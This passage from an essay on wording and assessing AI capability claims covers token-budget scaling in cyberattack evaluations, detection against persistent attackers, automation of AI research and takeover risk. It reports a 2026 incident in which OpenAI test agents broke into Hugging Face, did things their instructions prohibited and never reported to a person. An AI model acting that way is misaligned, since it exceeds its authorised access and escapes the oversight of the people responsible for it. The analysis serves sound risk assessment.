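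*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgement more directly, by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. The models don't have to carry out any research, so being able to make thousands of attempts is little help. On 92 pairs labelled by experts, the best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. Guessing would give 50 per cent on average, and about one guesser in 25 would reach 60 per cent by luck. In November, Sarah Wang tested three newer models. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

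Models that prove famous conjectures therefore seem to be poor at choosing research projects. But the labels record experts' opinions of the proposals, and nobody carried out both projects in each pair to see which turned out better. Experts in a young field may share mistaken preferences, so a model could disagree with them and be right. Guessing on 92 pairs would also often produce a score slightly below 50 per cent.

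## What the distinction changes in risk assessment

People who assess AI risk have a good argument for ignoring the difference between memory, effort and insight. If an AI system breaks into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer the same harm whether it needed ten thousand dull attempts or one clever idea. Harm depends on what a system achieves, so assessors should measure that and leave the question of how it was done to others.

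That is right about harm that has already happened, but a risk assessor has to use tests run under one set of conditions to estimate what a system will do under others, such as with a hundred times the spending or against a guarded target. Two systems with the same score can respond differently to such changes. For example, allowing ten attempts per task instead of one doesn't help a system that only remembers the solutions to a tenth of the tasks, but it raises the score of a system with a 10 per cent chance at every task from 10 to about 65 per cent.

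### Compute budgets in danger tests

Every test of a dangerous ability has a limited compute budget. Until late 2025 the size of the budget made little difference on hacking tasks, because models soon lost track of what they were doing and wasted the extra tokens. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Working with the security company Irregular, it found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed.

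AISI let models spend up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private hacking tasks. The models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If *S*(*T*) is the success rate with *T* tokens and *b* is the gain per doubling, then

$$S(T) \approx S(T_0) + b \log_2 \frac{T}{T_0}$$

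AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. A 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so *b* would be about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. The rule cannot hold indefinitely, since no success rate exceeds 100 per cent, and AISI warns that its samples were too small for precise rates. Still, a regulator who set the danger threshold at 20 per cent would pass this model after the small test and fail it after the large one. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60, though a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each.

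In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* described the effect using time horizons. On short hacking tasks, the best models' 80 per cent horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across the past year's models was also about 60 per cent steeper with the larger budget. If horizons doubled every five months at the small budget, they would double about every three months at the large one.

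Long tasks need many tokens, so they are the first to exhaust a fixed budget. AISI roughly estimates thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Its longest published example is a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack of this kind and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the budget without levelling off.

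Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so extra tokens don't replace skill. But extra attempts can narrow the gap in success rates between a more skilled model and a less skilled one. AISI reported that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If these were the exact chances per attempt, an attacker who had five attempts and needed only one success would succeed 99 per cent of the time with Mythos Preview and 83 per cent with GPT-5.5, which would make the weaker model nearly as useful.

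*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), the paper behind AISI's July post, compares testing a model on a tight token budget to judging a human expert under severe time pressure. It recommends that testers publish the whole curve of success against tokens instead of one score. The high-token end is a guide to what a rich government could do with the model, and the low-token end to what a poor criminal could do.

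An AI that can carry out a cyberattack can be dangerous even if hiring a human expert would cost less, because skilled people willing to commit the crime are scarce. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculated from AISI's data on Mythos that a human expert would carry out the simulated attack more cheaply, quickly and reliably. Even if that was correct at the prices of the time, it assumes that the attacker can find a willing expert.

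Token prices also fall. In October 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra cost $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, almost half the price of GPT-5.6 Terra (Willison, 2026). When the price halves, the same money buys twice as many tokens, which in AISI's example adds about 5 points to the success rate. After four or five halvings, 50 million tokens cost what 2 million cost before. A model that stays below a danger threshold on a $10 budget can therefore cross it later on the same budget, even if the model hasn't changed. Assessors can anticipate this by testing at budgets that only a few users can afford today.

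AISI and Irregular suggest measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded, and so reflects both price and persistence. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost per success is *c*/*p*. A system that succeeds once in a hundred attempts at $10 each therefore costs $1,000 per success. A great many people can afford that, so a success rate of 1 per cent is less harmless than it sounds.

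### Fast checks, slow checks and the software flaws of 2026

Larger budgets help most where a system can find out quickly whether it has succeeded. AISI saw the strongest gains in programming, hacking and mathematics. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of feedback. They gave six models five sets of problems under two conditions, with up to 999 submissions per attempt. In one condition the model learned after each submission whether its answer was right, and in the other it learned only that the program had saved the answer. The chance to resubmit improved results on all five sets. Feedback made the most difference on hard exam questions and software repairs. For exam questions, this kind of feedback is unrealistically generous, because outside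 a test nobody tells a person with a wrong answer to guess again. It is more realistic for hacking tasks, since an intruder usually knows whether an attempt has worked.

Repeated attempts are much harder to make in a laboratory than on a computer. A program that makes one attempt per second gets through 1,000 attempts in 17 minutes, while a laboratory that completes one trial a day needs nearly three years. Each trial also uses materials that somebody has to buy, and colleagues or suppliers may ask what they are for. A system that succeeds through repetition should therefore be less dangerous in a laboratory than you would expect from its scores on computer tasks. Knowledge and good ideas lose much less of their value there than repetition does, because they reduce the number of trials a person needs.

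This argument rests on arithmetic rather than measured results. Automated laboratories can run many trials in parallel, and simulations may replace some of those trials, although they verify results imperfectly. Where more computation reliably increases capability is also an open question, according to AISI. Still, the argument implies that tests for biological or chemical danger should give more weight to what a system knows and how well it judges than to how long it can keep working.

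Software flaws are the clearest real case where results are easy to check, because a system can often test a suspected flaw by running the program and checking whether it fails. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 flaws newly recorded that year, more than twice the total for 2025. Researchers found most of them with the help of AI, according to VulnCheck's figures in Loupia (2026), *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*.

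Attackers have used only a small share of them. The following counts come from Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, for VulnCheck, from Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, for Cisco's security researchers, and from Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, for Google's:

| Who counted | Flaws recorded | Flaws that attackers used |
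|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 100,222 in 2026 up to 13 November | 1,363, or about 1.4%, a stable share |
| Cisco Talos | up 105% on a year earlier | up 37% |
| Google | 5,045 in January, 10,740 in August | 141 from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025 |

The counts differ on the trend. A stable share of a doubled total means that the number of exploited flaws also doubled, whereas the Talos figures imply that the share fell by a third. The difference may arise because the teams use different lists of exploited flaws and cover different periods. Exploitation rose in all three counts, but neither VulnCheck nor Talos found it growing faster than discovery.

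Microsoft's monthly security updates are an extreme example. Before June, they covered about 100 flaws on average. In October, Talos counted 1,415, of which 85 were critical. Attackers had already used one.

Besides a flaw, an attacker needs a victim who runs the faulty software, can be reached and hasn't installed the fix, and a failed attempt may set off an alarm. Persistence made the easily checked part of the work much easier and the rest somewhat easier at best. Many of the people who search for flaws are also defenders, who report what they find so that someone can fix it. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quoted VulnCheck's view that AI was for now helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

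The low share is only partly reassuring. Cornelißen reports that, among flaws attackers used, the median time between publication and first use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Attackers may therefore still use many of the flaws recorded this autumn, and no list includes attacks that nobody noticed. Google's researchers also think attackers may find AI more useful for exploiting flaws that vendors have already announced and repaired than for finding unknown ones. If so, the danger depends more on how slowly people install repairs than on the number of flaws.

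These discoveries also create work for people. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have publicly taken reports of minor and moderate flaws since 26 October, so that more people can help to assess and fix them. More than 90 per cent of the reports they received in recent years were below "high" severity. Talos expects the surge in discoveries to subside once AI has worked through the old code. That is plausible if most of the flaws being found are mistakes that went unnoticed for years because nobody had the patience to look for them.

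### How detection stops persistence

Attempts against a guarded target have a cost that attempts at a mathematical proof do not, because a failure can give the attacker away. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that defenders catch each failed attempt with probability *d* and then shut the attacker out. An attempt succeeds with probability *p*, fails and gets caught with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, and fails unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Only an unnoticed failure leads to another attempt. Adding up the chances of succeeding on the first attempt, the second, the third and so on gives

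$$P(\text{success before being caught}) = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}$$

| Chance of success per attempt | No detection | 1% of failures caught | 10% of failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | tends to 100% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | tends to 100% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | tends to 100% | 92% | 53% |

Without detection, every attacker with any chance at all gets in eventually. If a guard detects one failed attempt in 100 and detection ends the campaign, an attacker who relies on persistence, with a 0.1 per cent chance per attempt, gets in 9 per cent of the time. This attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average but lasts for only about 91 before getting in or being caught. An attacker with a 10 per cent chance per attempt needs about ten and gets in 92 per cent of the time.

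The result depends almost entirely on how *p* compares with *d*. When the two are equal and small, the attacker succeeds about half the time. A guard therefore only has to be good relative to the attacker's chance of success per attempt.

Limits on the number of attempts work in a similar way. If a system allows only ten attempts in total and detects nothing, the attacker with a 0.1 per cent chance per attempt succeeds about 1 per cent of the time, and the one with a 10 per cent chance succeeds about 65 per cent of the time. If it allows ten attempts a day, the better attacker needs one day on average and the persistent one needs 100, which gives the defenders time to repair the weakness. These figures support Fowler's advice to plan for super-persistence, but suggest that super-persistence is the easier of his two problems.

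The formula holds only under some strong assumptions:

- The chance of success is the same for every attempt. A system that learns from its failures raises *p* as it goes, and defenders who learn from them lower it.
- Getting caught ends the campaign. If the attacker can simply return, detection only slows things down, so defenders need to repair what the failed attempt revealed and warn others.
- There is one target. Someone who tries a million organisations once each gives every one of them a single chance to notice, so defenders have to pool what they see.
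- Skill doesn't affect detection. In reality a cleverer attacker is probably also harder to notice, which makes the contrast in the table too small.

Raising *d* also has a drawback, because an alarm that catches more attacks usually goes off more often for legitimate users. Guards who have to investigate every mistyped password soon start ignoring the alarm.

A system that remembers every published flaw may break in on its first attempt, before any alarm or limit applies. An organisation can take away that advantage by repairing those flaws promptly. An attacker with new ideas is the hardest to plan for. Defenders can at best limit the damage from an attack they didn't foresee, for example by keeping copies of important data elsewhere and giving each program access only to what it needs.

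An assessor who has tested a system without guards can use the formula to estimate roughly how much guards would help. To do this, the assessor needs the system's chance of success per attempt, which a report that it "succeeded" does not include.

### From mathematics to AI research

The most important forecasts in risk assessment concern AI research itself, because AI systems that improve AI systems could make every other ability arrive sooner. Early in 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Tao, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his forecast in large part because he had watched AI advance so quickly in mathematics.

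In the terms used here, Patel thinks AI could transform AI research by having more persistence and memory than people, even without more insight. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics, and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Patel thinks AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand, so a proof they learn nothing from is of limited use to them, but an AI company wants a recipe that makes training cheaper or models better, and is happy to use one that nobody can explain. Patel also thinks the field has plenty of easy gains left for a system with "incredible persistence" and an unusual ability to connect ideas from neighbouring areas.

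Patel's historical example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Many researchers had already identified attention, its main component, as a way to handle long sequences. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. That is easier to say in hindsight, since researchers in 2015 also had many other ideas available that turned out not to work.

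AI research is slower to check than mathematics. Lean can definitively check a proof, but testing a new training method may take days on expensive chips, and a method that works on a small model may work less well on a large one. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a day and 1 per cent of its ideas work. It finds about one improvement a day, even if its agents generate a million ideas. If better judgement raises the share of ideas that work to 10 per cent, it finds about ten with the same chips. Once a company has more ideas than it can test, persistence in generating more adds nothing, and the rate of progress depends on their quality.

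Patel answered a related objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Cindy Wu, a critic on X, had argued that the hard part of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve without cheating. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text kept out of its training, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. Improvements made for one task also tend to help with others. The transformer's inventors wanted better translation, and it turned out to be good at producing text and images too.

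This is a fair reply for the early stages of training, where developers are trying to improve the prediction of unseen text itself. It is weaker for the abilities people most want, such as choosing a worthwhile project. Models did poorly at that in *TASTE*, and no one has a measure of it comparable to the one for text prediction. A system that makes a million attempts will also find whatever weaknesses a measure has.

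Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in early training than better designs did. The data had improved mostly because researchers filtered it better and learned to generate more of it. Patel takes this as a sign that machine-learning researchers can do this work without being experts in anything else. Patience also seems to help with it. The study covered only data and designs that their makers had published.

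Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance within three years to a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve themselves many times over by making better use of a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. He thinks the evidence for such a loop is too weak, and his median date for the full automation of work is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of the loop above 50 per cent and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. They agree that even Erdil's figure is high enough that a plan is needed.

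EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its own agents completed research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. In October the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

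Monitoring suits a worker who never gets bored, so the high figure there fits the idea that persistence is AI's main strength. The low figure fits less well, because a programmer can test this kind of code. A task can be hard even with a verifier, perhaps in this case because the tests are slow or the code has to satisfy many conditions at once.

These rates probably don't measure ability exactly. Researchers choose an agent's tasks and may assign harder ones as they come to trust it, which would hide some of the improvement. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users at OpenAI spend up to $23,000 a day on agents.

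The division of labour is at least as informative as the rates. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or pause. It also said that overall progress would probably lag behind its figures for code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. So OpenAI's agents have taken over much of the work that persistence can do, and people have kept most of the judgement. Patel's forecast can hold only if judgement turns out to matter little or AI acquires it soon. The results in mathematics make the second possibility more believable than it was a year ago, since the Unique Games proof apparently contained a new idea. But they come from a field where a system could check every step.

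### Whether catastrophe requires outsmarting

Causing great harm does not require great intelligence. The 1918 influenza virus, which had none, killed tens of millions of people. In 2017 WannaCry, a self-copying program, spread to about 150 countries within days and forced British hospitals to turn patients away. It did this by repeating a single exploit that its makers had not invented. An AI system that was no cleverer than a competent criminal, but ran continuously and could run as ten thousand copies, would be more adaptable than either. A system is therefore not shown to be safe by the fact that its successes came from memory and effort.

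Another view holds that only a superior intellect could bring about the worst outcome, in which people lose the ability to correct AI at all, because people respond to disasters. A security researcher stopped most of WannaCry's spread within hours by registering a web address that he noticed the program checked for, and the program could not adapt. People also disconnect machines, repair flaws, change the rules and warn one another, so each new attempt is less likely to succeed and more likely to be detected. A system that only repeats itself eventually loses such a contest. To win permanently, it would have to outsmart people by foreseeing countermeasures they had not yet thought of.

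The starkest recent warnings do concern systems of this kind. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He sees a 50 per cent chance that continuing at full speed ends disastrously, and wants to pause work on more capable AI until security and alignment have caught up. Kokotajlo expects people to lose control within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially.

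The argument from human correction has a gap, however, because correction takes time. A committee that meets once a week can't keep up with a system that tries a new approach every minute, even if the committee could have predicted each approach. Bostrom counted speed and numbers as separate forms of superintelligence for a similar reason. Some harms also leave nobody able to learn from them. And people may fail to correct a system they understand, because they depend on it or because a competitor would gain from the delay.

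Persistence may also lead to outsmarting. If Patel is right that patient trial and error is enough to improve AI, a system with no remarkable ideas of its own could help build a successor that has them, much as AlphaGo Zero's repeated searches produced good judgement. An assessor who finds only memory and persistence in a system can reasonably lower their estimate of how well it would resist correction today. That finding is much weaker evidence about its successor, so the assessor also needs to test how much the system speeds up AI research.

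## How to word a capability claim, and what the public takes from it

An assessor can publish the attempts, the cost and the failures, but most people will hear about a result from a headline. Either "AI outsmarts experts" or "It's only brute force" would fit nearly every success described so far. The first could lead readers to overestimate the AI's ability, and the second to underestimate it.

All three words of "AI outsmarts experts" are vague. "AI" may mean an unreleased model, a free chatbot or ten thousand agents working together. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that the term doesn't refer to any one thing, and that people who protest against "AI" as if it were a single agent reinforce AI companies' hype. "Experts" may mean one specialist with an hour to spare or a whole field with decades. "Outsmarts" leaves out the task, so a reader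 can easily conclude that a system that outsmarted mathematicians would also outsmart doctors and generals. The evidence is against that conclusion. Leading models that are very strong at mathematics scored close to chance at picking the better of two research proposals.

The "only" in "only brute force" invites readers to dismiss the ability itself, though "brute force" may fairly describe part of the work. However dull the method was, it broke an RSA factoring record that had stood for more than six years. "Only brute force" also suggests that progress will soon stop. Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, recounts that the AI sceptic Gary Marcus used the image of a wall in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out, and that the image returned in late 2024. Lovely claims that nobody knows when progress will stop, not that it must continue.

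A single word can make an idea sound absurd without any argument against it. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander remembers sceptics who granted that AI might become powerful if somebody could "magically" get billions of dollars of computing power. Companies then raised the billions by ordinary means.

Careful writers make this mistake too. In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* called the latest results stunning but said AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The proofs of the Navier–Stokes breakdown and the Riemann hypothesis followed within about three months. The claim may still be true of much that mathematicians do, such as choosing problems and training students, but because it doesn't name a task, nobody can tell whether those proofs refuted it.

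### Three descriptions of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The break-in clearly shows how much word choice can add to a claim about AI capability.

The first descriptions were fairly plain. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the company's account that an autonomous system had carried out the whole intrusion, whereas earlier attackers had used AI for individual tasks. Two days later, Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) called the attack "accidental". The word is right about OpenAI, which had not ordered a break-in, but it hides that the agents were working towards a goal.

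In August Dwarkesh Patel published *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, which tells the story of three successive civilisations of agents. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* describes it as the account most people were working from. Patel compares two agents that coordinated the others to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great, and describes the agents as "giddy with excitement". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, saw "a culture of emergent cooperation" with "enlightened self-sacrifice", and worried that AI systems coordinate better than people do.

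Security engineers mostly saw a badly run test. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, called it a systems problem more than an alignment problem, meaning that the engineering around the model was more at fault than what the model was trying to do. Martin Fowler used the word "super-persistent".

| Description | What the published accounts support | What the description adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Agent civilizations" | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, divided up work and left results that later agents used | Feelings, loyalty, politics and a history with heroes |
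| An ordinary security failure | OpenAI isolated and monitored the agents poorly | The impression that the agents did nothing new |
| Super-persistence | OpenAI had trained the model to keep trying when a task seems impossible | The impression that effort explains everything the agents achieved |

Of the three, super-persistence comes closest to naming a cause. Patel reports that OpenAI was training the model for this quality so that it could work on problems like decades-old mathematical conjectures. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks the agents later received were impossible. A system that has learned not to give up will look for other ways to succeed when it receives a task it can't do. However, persistence doesn't explain why the agents worked together so well, or why they did things their instructions prohibited. It also sounds like a character trait, which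 makes it easy to forget that a company chose to reward it.

### The argument over humanlike language

The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to Patel's account because it described the agents as having feelings and a sense of time, which nobody had shown. Seth makes his general case in Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, where he defines anthropomorphism as "the tendency to project humanlike qualities onto nonhuman things" because of similarities that may be superficial. Haldar agrees with Seth and would prefer the dry style of an air-crash report.

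A second objection is that humanlike language deflects blame. An opinion piece from VUB, a university in Brussels, argues that such language shields OpenAI's technical blunders from scrutiny and even earns the company admiration. It adds that OpenAI encouraged this by reporting the events as if the main actors were models that had "gone rogue". According to the piece, the agents had learned by trial and error what raised their score and had no malicious intentions, and people had designed the scoring and monitoring badly.

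Rao (2026) recounts a related point from the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf. We can judge an attacker's ability only relative to the defences it faced, because getting through an unlocked door proves less than getting through a locked one. This applies to any claim about a break-in, whether or not it uses humanlike words.

Patel answered the critics in an addendum. He thinks humanlike language comes naturally to anyone who reads the agents' messages, and says he would call an alien species that behaved this way a civilisation. He sees no value in avoiding words like "intention" and "motivation" when the behaviour makes no sense without them. He also says the danger is the same whatever words people use. If smarter models with similar incentives could manipulate the training of their successors, he argues, people should worry about losing control even if they insist on calling the models programs.

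In July, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* had already criticised arguments about terms. The article, which discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic, answered three dismissals from social media: that the attack was a marketing stunt, that agents have no intent, and that the model was merely imitating the hacker stories in its training data. It replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models and failed to notice for days, which made the company look bad. It granted that training data probably influences behaviour, but said a company whose data is being stolen has little reason to care where the thief got the idea. It also argued that people can both blame OpenAI and fear the models, because the company was responsible for what its models did and did not fully control them.

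That reply is sound, but it doesn't justify every humanlike word. "Goal", "plan" and "cooperate" help people predict what a system will do. If the agents divided up their work, for example, stopping one probably won't stop the rest. "Giddy with excitement" adds nothing to such predictions, and it suggests an inner life for which the only evidence is the agents' own excited phrases.

Rao calls this kind of overreach the Mitty effect, after Walter Mitty, the James Thurber character who turns small cues around him into heroic daydreams. A writer notices a real similarity, such as agents that leave notes for later ones, and thinks of a familiar story about inheritance and empires. The writer then adds loyalty, ambition and mortality from that story, and readers take these for findings. Rao thinks sceptics make a similar mistake when they infer from the ordinary security flaws that nothing unusual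 happened. Simple mechanisms can produce complex behaviour, as when ants coordinate a colony using chemical trails.

Rao then separates three claims that the quarrel had treated as one. The agents clearly made their own plans, and to some extent they organised themselves. Nobody has shown that they invented their own final goal, since they were apparently still trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set. Someone can accept all three statements without deciding whether the word "civilisation" fits.

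Even the neutral-looking evidence may have picked up some of this language. Patel points out that "collective" was the agents' own term, but language models learn their vocabulary from human writing, including many stories about rebels and conspiracies. METR, which investigated the incident, had far too much material for people to read in the time available, so it had AI systems do much of the analysis. It warned that these systems often took on the perspective of the agent whose records they were reading. Rao's essay appeared in a section of his newsletter that he labels as AI-assisted.

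A family metaphor can greatly change how a fact sounds. Fowler quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who observed that the agents never checked in with a human, and who imagined them addressing "parents at OpenAI". "No agent reported the activity to a person" is just as alarming, and it lets readers ask who should have been watching.

### Experiments on wording

Researchers have tested whether such choices affect readers, and the results are mixed. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 954 people to see descriptions of invented AI products in either humanlike or plain wording. Overall, the humanlike wording did not make people more likely to trust the products, and the kind of product seemed to matter more than the wording.

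*"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* by Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) reports two studies, with 397 and 622 people, in which the description of decision-making software stayed the same but its name changed. The name affected how complex people thought the software was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

After a portrait made with AI sold at auction for more than $430,000, the sale prompted Epstein, Levine and colleagues to study responsibility in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020). When the researchers described the AI as an agent instead of a tool, readers held the artist less responsible and the people who had built the technology more responsible. This doesn't quite match the fear that humanlike language shifts blame away from developers. But credit for a picture is quite different from blame for a break-in, so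 VUB's worry may still be right.

These three experiments compared humanlike language with plain language, or one label with another. None compared "it remembered more", "it tried longer" and "it had a better idea". They therefore don't directly support the plausible guess that "outsmarts" leads readers to expect too much and "brute force" too little. Researchers could test it by giving three groups the same account of a proof, each with a different one of these explanations, and asking them to predict how well the system would diagnose a rare disease. The difference between the groups' predictions would measure the effect of the wording.

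### Redefining intelligence after each success

When a machine succeeds at a task, people often decide that the task never needed intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. But if passing a test always shows that the test was bad, no machine could ever count as intelligent, and the word would be useless for describing machines.

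But sometimes the change of mind is right. In the same book, Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue then beat the world champion and could do nothing but play chess. That gave people who had believed great chess required general intelligence good reason to drop the belief.

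A revision is therefore justified when it rests on something learned about how the machine succeeded or what else it can do, not just on its success. For example, *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) describes Go programs that play far better than any human but have a persistent blind spot. Researchers have found weak strategies that exploit it to beat the programs and are simple enough for people to understand. This is new evidence that the programs' skill differs from a human champion's, though it would be stronger if anyone had searched for blind spots in human champions as thoroughly.

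It also helps if a machine could meet the new standard. Guo contrasts ARC-AGI-2, a set of fixed puzzles, with ARC-AGI-3, the collection of unfamiliar games. Leading systems scored roughly 90 to 93 per cent on the puzzles, above the reported human average of about 66, but only about 8 to 30 on the games, where the human standard is 100. The games had rules and a scale that everyone could see, so someone who moved from the first test to the second was not simply refusing to concede. Systems have already improved on the games, from below 1 per cent in March.

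Mathematicians are going through such a revision now. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that theorems, proofs and refutations were "always the residue of the work, not its product", and that the product is human understanding. This standard is more than an excuse to discount machthe work of machines, because it long predates their ability to produce theorems in quantity. Collas wrote in August, awkwardly soon after they had begun to do this, but Bessis quotes Bill Thurston, who died in 2012, to the same effect. Applying the standard consistently also means giving less credit to a human mathematician whose correct proof nobody understands.

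Guo goes further. When judging a paper as a human achievement, he would subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. This may be a workable way to divide credit, but it would be useless as a measure of what AI can do, because the human share is defined as whatever the tools can't yet do and so shrinks with each new model.

A revision also changes only what a success is evidence of. If chess doesn't require general intelligence, Deep Blue still won.

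### What a claim should include

A good claim gives readers enough information to judge how far a success extends. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, comes close in one sentence, which says that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance "at traditional forecasting questions". This tells readers both the task and whom AI is compared with. Alexander then asks how much the success fades on other kinds of question, which nobody has checked, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

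A full claim about a capability covers seven points:

- **The task.** This includes which system did it, because a result from an unreleased model may tell a reader little about the product on their phone.
- **The rival, and the rival's conditions.** The AI persuaders' lead over coached debaters, for example, disappeared at human speed and length. For a break-in, the conditions include the state of the defences.
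- **The attempts and the cost.** Tokens, hours or money are a better measure than the number of prompts.
- **The failures.** A system that solved nine problems out of ten is very different from one that solved nine out of 353.
- **The sources.** Readers need to know whether the system could search the internet, and whether anyone has looked for earlier solutions.
- **The human help.** Someone chose the problem, and may also have suggested the method, rejected bad drafts or picked the best of several answers.
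- **The check.** Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but only people who know the literature can say whether its idea is new.

Parts of this are already normal practice. Terence Tao and other contributors keep a public page on AI contributions to the Erdős problems. They distinguish new solutions from ones that turned out to be in the literature already, and they list literature searches and translations into Lean separately. They also warn that the problems differ enormously in difficulty and that people seldom report failures. Readers can't calculate a success rate from the page because most failures are missing from it.

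Guo proposes that mathematicians disclose what they used AI for, such as finding literature, searching for counterexamples, repairing a proof or drafting the text. He would also give them a little credit for clearly describing the approaches that failed. He thinks nobody can reliably detect hidden AI use from a paper's style, so a rule that depended on detection would punish honest authors.

Guo illustrates this by labelling some results from the summer. He describes the counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture as mainly constructing counterexamples and checking them with exact algebra. He describes an advance on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which came before the full proof, as retrieval from other fields, parallel search through strategies, symbolic computation and formal verification. These labels are much more informative than "AI solved it". Retrieval corresponds roughly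 to out-remembering, and parallel search to out-persisting.

The list has no label for the decisive idea, because Guo reserves decisive observations and reformulations for people. This is a problem for the Riemann proof, where Claude proposed some of the decisive steps, according to Levent Alpöge. Disclosure by function should include "proposed the main idea" and let the authors say who or what did, because that is what readers most want to know.

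Guo would also keep product names out of the public description, to avoid advertising, and put the exact system in a separate technical record. This makes sense for a journal that judges a mathematician's work, but a public claim about what AI can do needs to include the system's name and version, since the next model may behave quite differently.

A headline can't fit all seven points, but it can name the task and avoid "outsmarts", and the first paragraph can hold most of the rest. Mowshowitz's one-line news item, that Claude and Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, is better than most because it includes the system, the human partner and the result, without any claim about how they did it.

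### Four headlines rewritten

"GPT-5 solves ten unsolved problems" is close to what an OpenAI executive wrote in October 2025. A better version would be:

> GPT-5 found published solutions to ten mathematical problems that a well-known website listed as open. Two mathematicians gave it the problems and told it to search the internet. In one case it also supplied a short missing step.

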